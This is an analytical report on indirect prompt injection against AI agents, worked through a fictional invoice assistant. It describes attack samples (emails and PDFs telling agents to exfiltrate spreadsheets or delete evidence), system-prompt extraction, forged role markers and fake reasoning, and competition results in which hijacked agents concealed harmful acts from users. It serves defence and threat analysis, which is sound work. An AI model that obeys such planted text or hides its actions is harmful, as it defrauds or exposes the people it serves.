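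Criminals can also buy tools for indirect injection. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, describes sellers on closed forums who develop, refine and advertise them. Tarre (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, that subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The tools generate hostile emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. One PDF sample contained instructions for an agent to stop its task and email spreadsheets to the attacker. A calendar sample combined the payload and the cleanup in a single text, with instructions to upload information and then delete the evidence of the instruction.

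An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the product works. Tarre adds that the attackers were still experimenting and that agents might not process the hidden text as intended. Yaniv Miron, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, told him that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than exploitation in the wild. Proofpoint would profit from the opposite conclusion, which makes Miron's remark more credible.

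The April finding is therefore out of date on sophistication, at least for the two campaigns that Zscaler found. It has held up better on coordination, since nothing in Mascellino's account connects those campaigns. As late as November, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that several of the advertised techniques had been experimental when Proofpoint studied them, and that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Tools that anyone can rent could make similar attacks widespread even if the buyers never coordinate.

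### What each method misses

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling public web pages | How much planted text there is, and on which sites | Private email, pages behind a login, and pages that show the text only to AI agents |
| A security vendor's monitoring of web and email traffic | Text in places where real users and agents might meet it | Traffic the vendor doesn't handle, and text its detectors don't recognise |
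| Watching criminal forums | What sellers offer, and at what price | Whether buyers use it, and whether it works |
| Running a test agent on a hostile page | Which models obey in that set-up | What other people's agents did on the same page |

The web searches are also biased towards crude attacks, because they look for stock phrases. The forged finance notice in the invoice attack would contain none, since it only has to read like an ordinary notice about new bank details. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound, and say they would also miss injections in images, in disguised text and in languages other than English. A targeted attack is even harder to find, because its text may exist only in one email to one company.

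Attack chains are almost invisible from outside because the later stages take place in the victim's systems, when the agent writes to its memory, makes a payment or deletes a message. A crawl that found the opening text of a four-stage attack would record it as one injection. The near absence of chains from these counts is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

The same difficulty applies to confirming victims. Proof would have to come from the victim's logs, and the victim needs a reason to check them. A company that has paid a valid invoice to the wrong account may learn of it only when the supplier complains, and may then blame a careless employee or a hacked mailbox. Even a company that finds the injected text has little incentive to publish it.

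### Ordering the invoice assistant's routes

The invoice assistant doesn't browse the web, so the largest counts have little bearing on it. For this agent, one hidden instruction in a real invoice email is stronger evidence than thousands of messages from website owners to visiting bots.

| Priority | Route | Closest evidence of attackers' interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier's email to a payment, directly or through memory | The invoice email that Barracuda described, and the fake documentation page that asked agents to pay |
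| 2 | Supplier's email to internal documents, then a reply to the outsider | The PDF sample that told an agent to email out spreadsheets, and 13 crude attempts at data theft on the web |
| 3 | Filed attachment to a payment | Tools for sale that generate hostile PDF files |
| 4 | New message to a colleague or another supplier | The Morris II research demonstration |

Payment fraud comes first because both the evidence and the possible loss support ranking it there. Barracuda's example still needed an employee to send the money, whereas the invoice assistant can pay without one. A leak of contracts could cost as much as a bad payment, so an operator with unusually sensitive documents might reasonably swap the first two rows. There is less evidence for the third route, but the account-number check at the payment tool would cover it too. The DeBank result gives some support to such a check, though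 judging a website is a different task from paying an invoice. The check would have to compare the account number with a record of bank details that no email can alter.

The fifth route on the map, a doctored daily summary or deleted emails, has no row because it does no harm unless another attack has succeeded. It belongs with whichever other route the operator is working on. The calendar sample shows that somebody has at least written the instruction for it.

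Within the first route, a short attack deserves attention before a long one. Barracuda's invoice email contained no probing and stored nothing for later. An attacker who can get new bank details accepted with one message has no reason to send three more, and a longer attack becomes attractive only once the operator has blocked the short one.

The operator can check this ranking against its own mail. It could quickly search the past year's messages for invisible text, hidden comments and zero-width characters. Any instructions to an AI system that it found there would be direct evidence that attackers are interested in this particular company. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that they are not, because a well-written forgery can look like an ordinary message and needs no hidden text.

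## Limiting what an attacker can learn by probing

The invoice attack began with an email containing an ordinary question about how the company handles invoices. The attacker learned from the assistant's answer which checks to satisfy and what amount to stay under. A search of the mailbox for hidden instructions would not find the attacker's email.

### What the attacker wants to know

An attacker who probes an agent wants its system prompt, which contains the agent's rules, and the names and required inputs of its tools. The attacker also wants to learn the format of records such as payment confirmations, to forge them convincingly. Knowing the checks and the order in which they run is useful too, because the attacker can ignore any check that runs only after the money has been sent.

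In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stolen system prompt helps a later injection. The target was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the injection only had to make it print a set sentence. The injection succeeded 13% of the time without the stolen prompt and 77% of the time with the version that their best extraction method recovered.

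Part of that gain probably comes from wording. The injection without the prompt bluntly ordered the model to ignore its instructions, while the one with it used a gentler pretext. One older extraction method recovered only 0.3% of the prompts' key terms on average, yet injections that included its output succeeded 41% of the time. The gap between 41% and 77%, which is still large, is therefore a fairer estimate of what accurate knowledge adds.

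### How attackers probe

The simplest way to probe an assistant is to ask it questions. Akamai, a security company that sells a firewall for AI applications, asked plain questions of public assistants on more than 170 websites. The assistants answered 85% of the questions about what they could do and 40% of those about what they were not allowed to do. When asked whether they could search documents or a knowledge base, 54% answered, and all of those said yes.

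Akamai counted 45% of its questions about tools as successful, including those where the assistant answered that it had none. Only 24% of the successful answers, or about 11% of all replies to those questions, admitted to having any tools. None of the assistants admitted to holding confidential data, although Akamai judged that some must have had it to do the tasks they described.

Attackers may be able to ask the same questions of agents that an operator considers internal. Zenity Labs warns that outsiders can sometimes reach such agents through misconfigured gateways or connections that developers opened for a test.

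An attacker who can't talk to the agent can still learn its prompt by planting a tool or text for it to read. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, a 2025 paper, describes an attack called ToolLeak, in which the attacker supplies a tool whose description leads the agent to pass its system prompt as one of the tool's inputs. A filter on the agent's replies to the user would miss this, because the prompt leaks through a tool call. Li and colleagues planted text on web pages that led screen-operating agents to type out parts of their prompts. Across six agents, the best method recovered from 4% to 77% of the key terms.

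Injected text can also instruct the agent to inspect its own environment during the attack, without sending anything back to the attacker. Brodt and colleagues say the first demonstration was the attack they call APwT, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in August 2024 in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*. (Nassi is an author of both papers.) This method suits an attacker who plants text on a website without knowing which application will read it. An attacker who has already studied a particular product can write the steps in advance instead.

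A defence against one of these methods may not work against another. For example, limiting how many messages a user can send does not stop injected text that makes the agent survey every tool in a single run.

### A flight without payment

Akamai followed its survey with a worked example. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that can search for flights, take payments, issue bookings and send email. The attacker wants a confirmed booking without paying for it.

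The attacker begins by requesting borderline actions and noting how Varda words its refusals. Varda paraphrases its rules when it explains these refusals. The attacker learns from this that Varda must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record, and so knows to fake that record.

The attacker next learns the names and inputs of Varda's tools by asking direct questions and reading its detailed error messages. The booking tool requires a transaction number from an earlier payment, so the attacker can't skip the payment without supplying a number. The attacker uses the remaining probes to learn the format of payment records and what the system stores. The attacker can then insert a fake payment result into the conversation, and Varda goes ahead with the booking.

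The attacker can use this knowledge only because the booking tool accepts whatever transaction number Varda passes to it. If the tool looked the number up in the payment database, it would find nothing and refuse the booking, even if the attacker knew the whole system prompt. The tool would also need to confirm that the payment was for this booking, or the attacker could reuse the number of a real payment for a cheaper one. Amit likewise advises having every back-end tool validate its own inputs. Since he invented both Varda and its flaw, the scenario can't show how many real systems lack the check.

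### How small answers add up to a secret

Sometimes the attacker wants the information itself. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) simulated a company assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with access to internal documents and email. Its system prompt forbade it from disclosing confidential information, and a classifier screened for injections. The attacker, either an employee without clearance or an outsider who had tricked one into helping, asked a series of mild questions instead of requesting the secret outright.

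One of their examples is a nine-digit project code. There are $10^9$ possible codes, so the attacker's initial uncertainty is $H(S) = \log_2(10^9)$, or about 30 bits. A truthful yes-or-no answer reveals one bit when both answers are equally likely. Asking whether the first digit is five or higher halves the number of possible codes, and each further question can halve it again.

Write $S$ for the secret and $O_t$ for the answer to question $t$. The information leaked over $T$ questions is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it:

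$$I(S; O_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(S; O_t \mid O_{1:t-1}) \le T\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the most that any single answer reveals. To learn the whole secret, the attacker therefore needs at least

$$T \ge \frac{H(S)}{\ell}$$

questions. With yes-or-no answers $\ell$ is one bit, which gives 30 questions for the project code. Refusals can count as answers too, because "I cannot provide that" and "I don't know" may tell the attacker whether the information exists.

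The bound offers limited reassurance, because an operator can't readily measure $\ell$ for a model that answers in free text. In one of the simulations, the attacker rebuilt a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns, an average of over 20 words a turn, which is far more than one bit. Even at one bit per answer, a limit of ten questions a day would protect the project code for only three days.

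The safest value of $\ell$ is zero. An operator can achieve this for retrieved documents if the search software fetches only what the person asking is allowed to read. Balashov and colleagues recommend this, and they also tested differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the model. It cut the precision of guesses about whether a given text had been in the training data from 90% to about 50%, which is chance. But it protects only what the model learned in training, not documents that the software places in the context.

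Permissions don't help when the agent is allowed to give each answer. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) studies an attacker who asks a public agent ordinary questions and gradually reconstructs the collection of documents behind one of its tools. The operator is happy to release any one of those answers but doesn't want the collection copied.

### How much of a system prompt attackers recover

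*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% success in extracting system prompts from 41 commercial models, using an AI agent that could choose from 28 questioning techniques. An extraction counted as a success if repeated attempts produced similar answers, whether or not those answers matched a real prompt. Only 2% of the results were verbatim, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines.

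Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. The researchers reached the models through a general access service, so some models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal.

Their tests with known prompts are more informative. Across four leading models of January 2026, the recovered text scored an average of 0.72 for similarity in meaning to the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. The average fell to 0.68 with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and to 0.59 with a long instruction that described the attack techniques. Against Gemini CLI, a real coding product whose prompt is in its published source code, the score was 0.87.

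Li and colleagues found that a plain instruction had a larger effect, cutting the share of key terms their attack recovered from 50% to 15%, though similarity in meaning fell only from 81% to 73%. Together, the two studies suggest that such an instruction protects specific details better than the general sense. Li and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the instruction, so a more persistent attacker might recover some of those details. They also found that extraction was harder when the prompt was long and structured, and when the software showed users only the final output.

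### What the operator can change

The operator can treat the system prompt as public and keep passwords, account numbers and customers' names out of it. Rules that software can enforce are better moved from the prompt into code, though this takes engineering time and some rules need judgement that only the model or a person can supply. A developer may later paste a key into the prompt to get something working, so it makes sense to scan the prompt for secrets at every change. Secrets need to be removed because telling the model not to reveal them is not enough. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, models disclosed protected personal details in 21% to 75% of sessions, depending on the model, and stronger privacy instructions did not reliably stop them.

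The software can also show the model only the tools that the current user and task require, since the model can't describe a tool it hasn't been given. An unusual task may then fail for lack of a tool, and staff who run into this too often will ask for every tool to be switched back on. The restriction also does little against an attacker who takes over a colleague's account with wider access.

The software can return the same error message whether a record doesn't exist or is off limits, and keep the details in an internal log. Honest users then can't correct their mistakes and will contact support more often. The model also loses details it uses to repair its tool calls. If the software gives the model the full message and hides it only from the user, the model may reveal it when answering a later question.

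Rate limits work best against secrets that leak a little at a time. They protect a system prompt much less, because 85% of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested revealed theirs on the first attempt. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) gives some idea of how a limit affects an attacker who is listing tools. An automated questioner, limited to five rounds per run, questioned a deliberately vulnerable banking agent in 20 runs. It found the first nine tools in every run, but one of the later ones in only 45% of runs. Three independent runs would still find that tool at least once about 83% of the time ($1 - 0.55^3$), so a limit per conversation mostly makes the attacker start new conversations. A limit per user also restricts legitimate heavy users, and an attacker with several accounts can get around it.

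Monitoring can detect a series of probing questions even when each one looks harmless. Balashov and colleagues built a detector whose signals include unusual wording, successive questions that refine one another, and refusals. They report in their introduction that it caught 96% of attacks with false alarms on 5% of normal conversations, but their results table lists 75% at the same false-alarm rate. They wrote the test conversations themselves, so both figures could be wrong for real users.

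The discrepancy hardly matters to the person who reads the alerts. If an agent has 1,000 conversations a day and one of them is an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 false alerts for at most one real one. Many of the 50 will come from curious users, since people who are new to an assistant ask what it can do and what it isn't allowed to do. A mild automatic response is therefore more practical than investigating each alert. Balashov and colleagues simulated cutting off access to internal data for the rest of a suspicious conversation, which stopped most attacks but also interrupted some legitimate users. An attacker who spreads the questions over several weeks may never trigger an alert.

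Decoys produce fewer alerts. The operator adds a false record or a tool that no genuine task needs, and investigates whenever the agent uses it. A decoy tool seems best suited to catching injected text that makes the agent list its tools and try them out. But the model may call the decoy by mistake, and an attacker who already knows which real tool to use has no reason to try it. The evidence for decoys is thin. In one small trial, Balashov and colleagues trained a model to summarise text marked as sensitive instead of quoting it. They compare this to a honeytoken, a planted item that reveals whoever uses it, but the training might reduce leaks without alerting anyone.

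### Whether hiding the prompt is worth the trouble

Zheng and colleagues conclude that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". Of the 41 models in their study, 33 revealed their prompts after a single request, but one of the most resistant took 11 turns. This gives some support to hiding the prompt anyway, which might seem worthwhile if it makes an attacker work harder, even though it eventually fails.

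The importance of that extra work depends on how the attacker reaches the agent. In a public chat window, an automated attacker can take ten more turns with almost no effort. By email, a person may read each message, and repeated questions from one sender stand out. Partial secrecy also protects the agent less than it seems to, because an attacker can work from an imperfect copy of the hidden text, as the *QueryIPI* attacks on coding agents did.

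A one-line instruction not to reveal the prompt is short enough to include anyway, though Zheng and colleagues found that extraction worked slightly better with it than without it on one model, Claude Opus 4.5. A long list of known attack techniques is harder to justify because it takes up context, may make the agent refuse honest questions, and, if it leaks, lets the attacker learn which techniques the operator expects. With either one, the operator has to design the payment tool as if the attacker had read the prompt.

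### Answering suppliers' questions

The invoice assistant's system prompt gives the amount above which a person reviews a payment. The operator can move that figure into the payment tool, which would hold larger payments for review and return only a confirmation of receipt to the assistant. The assistant then can't reveal the amount. It may still tell a stranger that invoices must match a purchase order, but most suppliers know that already.

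The assistant can answer other questions about procedure with a fixed reply that links to a public page for suppliers, and pass anything the page doesn't cover to the finance department. When a supplier asks about a particular invoice, the software should let the assistant search only that supplier's records. Staff will have to answer some emails the assistant handles today.

The operator can also set an alert for any supplier that asks about payment checks and then sends new bank details within a few weeks. Honest new suppliers do this too, because they want to know how to get paid, so the alert should prompt a phone call to a number already on file rather than block the supplier. With 40 supplier conversations a day, even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean only two unnecessary calls.

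A fictitious supplier in the internal documents could serve as a decoy. If its name appears in an outgoing email, the assistant has probably searched more widely than it should have. The finance department would have to keep the false record out of its audits, and the decoy would not expose an attacker who asks about only one real supplier.

Even if the assistant never mentions the review limit, a supplier could work it out by noticing which invoices take longer to pay. If the limit is below $50,000 and the attacker needs it to the nearest $500, there are 100 possibilities, and seven well-chosen invoices would be enough to find it. Each would need a genuine purchase order, which rules out most strangers, but someone who has broken into a long-standing supplier's mailbox could work out the limit from past payments. The company could hide the delay by paying all invoices on the same day each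 week, provided that reviewers finish in time and suppliers accept the wait.

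## Telling real operator instructions from forged ones

Once the attacker knows how the invoice assistant works, they send the second email, which contains the forged finance notice about a supplier's bank details. A human clerk could check with the finance team in person, but the assistant has only the text in its context, so whether the forgery succeeds depends on how the model determines who wrote that text.

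### How a conversation becomes one text

Role markers are the tags that separate one speaker's text from the next in the context. They are normally reserved symbols that ordinary typing can't produce. But if the software converts outside text carelessly, an attacker can spell out a marker in an email and the software will turn it into a real one. The email then appears to end early, and the text after the marker looks like a new message from someone with more authority.

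Protecting the markers isn't enough, because models also use style to identify the speaker, as the gardening experiment showed. Simply claiming that text comes from the user can also work. Ye and colleagues put one command, to send out a private file, into 212 templates and measured how strongly each registered inside the model as the user's words. Only 24% of the templates claimed that the text came from the user, but every template in the top 5% did.

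Text also registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the context, and adding system markers later on made no difference. An operator who inserts a correctly marked reminder halfway through a long session therefore can't assume it will carry as much weight as the original system prompt. These measurements come from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

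### Whom the attacker imitates

AI companies publish an order of authority for the text a model reads. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, combined several companies' documents into one ranking. The model maker's rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the operator's prompt and the user's messages. Tool results, web pages, uploaded files, automatically saved memories and text quoted in a user's message have no authority. Under this ranking, the invoice assistant should not take orders from any email, even a genuine one from the finance director.

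The same paper introduces PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, whatever the attack's goal or delivery route. The attacker can manipulate the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easy it is to read on inspection, the reason to comply, the situation the model seems to be in, or the form of the response. PIAtlas classifies text formatted to look as if it came from a more trusted channel as structural spoofing. Most attacks combine several techniques, so a forged notice might also invent a deadline as a reason to comply, which a filter that looks only for fake formatting would miss.

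An attacker who imitates the operator typically formats the injected text as a system prompt or as a formal document that supposedly replaces the existing rules. Imitating the operator can have the broadest effect, because an operator can change what the agent does for everyone.

Imitating the user is more useful when the agent needs approval. The attacker can write a short fake exchange in which the agent asks for confirmation and the user agrees. If the model mistakes the exchange for real history, it has no reason to ask again.

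A forged tool result can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. In the flight-booking scenario, the attacker inserted a fake payment record and the agent took it as real. Agents have to rely on tool results for facts, so a model that refuses every instruction in a tool result can still believe false information in one.

The attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning, which many models write out before they act. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent that had to summarise a web page and had access to a private file. A command hidden in the page to upload the file worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it worked 26% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

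The quality of the argument hardly mattered. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the forged reasoning with the same argument but in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This result could not have been predicted from the published ranking, because a model's scratchpad has little or no authority in it.

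### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested these forgeries on a larger scale in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operate a screen.

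Each scenario had an ordinary task and one slot for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

An attempt normally had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful act, and a language model scored whether the final reply hid the attack. In some scenarios the reply also had to give the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios used only the first test, and two used only the second.

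Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios left after excluding four pilots, attackers broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so attackers were not running out of ideas when the competition ended. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its resistance than the model's general ability.

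The organisers used a language model to label the techniques in each attempt. These are the ones that forge a source:

| Form of the forgery | Whom it imitates | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning | The model itself | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake delimiters and syntax | Whoever seems to speak after the false boundary | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Fake user and assistant messages | The user, and the model's earlier replies | 56,909 | 3.7% |
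| Forged tool or service output | A tool | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Fake system prompt | The operator | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Claimed authority or identity | An administrator, a developer or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |

The average attempt combined about four techniques, so the table can't show what any one of them adds. The rates are close together, so a defence that blocked only fake system prompts would leave an attacker with several alternatives that work about as well.

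Fake reasoning was the most successful attack in both studies, but its success rate was 4.3% in the competition and 56% to 70% for Ye and colleagues. Several differences could have lowered the competition's rate. Ye and colleagues had a language model copy the target's own reasoning style, whereas the competition hid the models' names, so participants often had to guess the style. The competition also counted every clumsy attempt, usually required concealment, and switched off reasoning in most of the models.

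One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes in wording. It presented the conversation as a simulation and added a fake control panel, so that the model treated the injected text as privileged commands. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks in this group. An attacker who finds such a template can reuse it against otherwise unrelated operators who run the same kind of model.

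The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An operator who runs a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against a stronger one. Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally broken, so one failed replay doesn't show that the vulnerability is fixed.

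### How often the hijacked agents hid it

The two tests give a rough idea of how often a user could have learned of the attack from the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those hijacked runs also passed the test on the reply. Dziemian and colleagues give the 53% as the rate for passing both tests, but it must be the share of hijacked runs, because 16% times 53% is 8.5%, the model's overall success rate. The share was 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

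On these models, between a quarter and a half of the hijacked runs ended in a reply that passed. The other hijackings weren't necessarily obvious to a user, because a reply needed a high score on every criterion to pass. An agent that hid the act but gave a weak excuse could fail. Someone who reads only the invoice assistant's daily summary might catch some hijackings but shouldn't expect to catch most of them.

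### What the competition leaves out

Participants knew the exact harmful act they had to cause and could read the whole conversation before their attack. A real attacker would first have to find out much of this by probing. Participants also had only one turn to make the agent act, so the results don't cover attacks in which the attacker adapts to the agent's replies. The organisers switched off the vendors' filters, and ten of the 13 models ran without reasoning. Reasoning may help, since one model, Kimi K2, resisted replayed attacks slightly better with it on.

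Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do, because the attackers knew so much. Stronger attackers have since done better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark, in which one very strong attack broke Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, about nine times its rate in the competition. With 100 attempts the figure was 63%. (If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, it would have been over 99%, so some scenarios resist even persistent attackers.)

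OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to find injections automatically. On a replica of the competition, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The competition's rates are better read as an average over hundreds of people whose skill varied widely.

### Later rounds and newer models

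Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also mentions a newer contest against agents in software that companies ship, which should show how much the surrounding safeguards help.

Developers now often report the share of scenarios an attacker can break within 15 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures of 2.0% for its own Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which it says it funds itself (Gray Swan, 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3%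 for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, also within 15 attempts.

The July and December figures may come from different sets of attacks, so small differences between them mean little. But the range from 2.3% to 94.3% is wide enough to make the choice of model one of an operator's most important decisions about forged instructions. Forged formats are also still a threat. At the launch, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned about long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

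The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. Willison (2026) accepts that such training makes attacks much harder, but even after 6,000 attempts on one assistant had failed, he advised against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage. Payments to a stranger's account, for example, often can't be reversed.

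### Cleaning and labelling outside text

The first defence is to replace any role markers in outside text with harmless characters before the software adds it to the prompt. This takes almost no computation. Each replacement is worth logging as a possible attack, because a supplier has no ordinary reason to type a role marker. A coding agent that reads documentation about language models will produce more false alarms.

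Cleaning removes only the marker, so a passage can still sound like the operator. In principle, a second model could rewrite every email in a neutral style, and the drop from 61% to 10% in the rewriting test suggests that this might weaken forged reasoning. But Ye and colleagues used rewriting to find out why the attack worked and did not propose it as a defence. Rewriting would add a model call for every email and might garble an account number. The rewriting model would also have to read the hostile text, and changing the style would not remove a plain claim to be the finance department.

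The next defence is to label where text came from. Microsoft isolates untrusted input with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The software might put a boundary around an email, or insert a symbol between all its words to mark the whole text. If it uses a boundary, it should generate a new random one each time. Otherwise an attacker who has seen the boundary can write the closing marker inside the email, so that the text after it appears to come from outside the email.

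A label needs an instruction that tells the model what to do with it. Reflection tested one such instruction on 11 models, telling the agent to treat tool results as data, ignore any instructions inside them and carry on with the user's task. Every test episode used the same planted message, written to look as if it came from the user. On one of the two benchmarks, attack success fell from 3.1% to 0.3% for Reflection's own model, from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose or fell by a few points, which is probably mostly noise with fewer than 100 tasks.

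The few lines of text take little effort to add and produce a large reduction, so an operator has little reason to leave them out. But the test used one fixed message that wasn't designed to get around the instruction, and Reflection says that the results don't cover attackers who adapt. GPT-OSS-120B still followed the message in 11.6% of episodes on the second benchmark.

The instruction also has a gap that better wording can't close. It lets tool results supply values for the next step, such as a file path or an identifier, because an agent that couldn't use them would be useless. A bank account number is also a value, so if an email contains new account details for the supplier but no commands, the assistant can use them and pay the attacker without violating the instruction.

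### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". Training gives the model conflicting instructions and rewards it for following the one from the higher-ranking source. A later method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the answer that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

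A SecAlign model from Meta did poorly in the Gray Swan competition. The organisers' collection of successful attacks, which includes at most nine per model and scenario, contains 217 against it and 44 against Opus 4.5. An operator therefore can't rely on a model just because its developer trained it specifically against injection. The comparison doesn't show that SecAlign is useless, because the two models differ in much more than this training.

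Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist hidden commands mostly because the commands resemble attacks they saw in training, which doesn't help when an attacker writes a different one. A model that recognised the passage as outside text should be protected against new attacks too.

In a study described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks. The worst of them succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model with the larger training set, and in 11 against the other model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection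 contained more copies and hardly any new ideas. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is weak evidence of protection unless the vendor also states how many different techniques those attacks represent.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of tasks chosen for being vulnerable. Because the check concerns the action more than who requested it, convincingly forging the operator's instructions helps an attacker less. The check should work best when the user's request is specific. "Process the new invoices" is vague enough that paying a supplier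 at a new account could seem to serve it.

Training can suppress a known forgery. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that fake reasoning from an early version of GPT-Red fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but fools GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, less than 10% of the time. Ye and colleagues would expect such training to have side effects. A model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning may also trust its real reasoning less, and one that learns to distrust uploads may refuse a genuine request.

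That drawback hasn't shown up in the published tests. OpenAI found no increase in unnecessary refusals, and one PIPETTE-trained model completed 65% of its ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training. But ordinary tasks may not reveal the drawback, because it would affect genuine requests that resemble attacks, such as a finance director's instruction to send a contract to a new law firm.

Most operators rent their model and can't train it. They can compare how models treat forged text before choosing one, and test again whenever the vendor replaces the model, since the new version may behave differently.

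### Separate channels for instructions and data

Some researchers have tried to keep instructions separate from data, much as a parameterised query does. StruQ reserves special separators for the instruction and data parts of the input, removes those separators from the data, and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. Other designs add a signal to each token that marks it as instruction or data. The software sets this signal, so an attacker who controls only the text can't change it.

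This stops attackers from forging the marker, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the signal, because the model still has to learn in training what the signal means. Ye and colleagues suggest a useful test for such designs, which is to measure whether the model internally represents outside text as outside text when the text imitates a trusted speaker. Operators who access a model through a vendor's interface can't add such a channel themselves.

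### What a signature can and can't prove

Companies already have a reliable way to show that a message is genuine, which is to sign it digitally. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message's exact text. Anyone with the matching public key can run a program to check that the signature fits both the key and the text. The check fails if the text has changed at all, even by one digit in an account number.

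Signing the operator's instructions and telling the model to obey only signed ones doesn't reliably stop forgeries, because the model can't be relied on to do the arithmetic needed to check a signature. It sees the signature as a string of characters next to a message, and an attacker can add a similar string or simply state that the signature has been verified. The model then has to judge that claim by how it sounds, and the templates presented as coming from the user show how well such claims can work.

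A signature helps when software checks it before the model sees the message. The software looks up which key may change which settings, rejects any message that fails the check, and loads only the approved text into the system prompt. It should also check the date and a serial number, because an attacker could otherwise resend a genuine policy that the company has since withdrawn. The drawbacks are that someone must guard the key and every change takes a little longer.

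Even then, the signature proves only that the approved text is genuine. An attacker can still imitate that text in the next email, and the model may still treat the imitation as genuine. To stop the forgery from having an effect, the software must also check that each action is authorised before carrying it out. For example, a payment tool that accepts a new account number only with a signed approval from the finance department will refuse the attacker's number even if the forgery fools the model.

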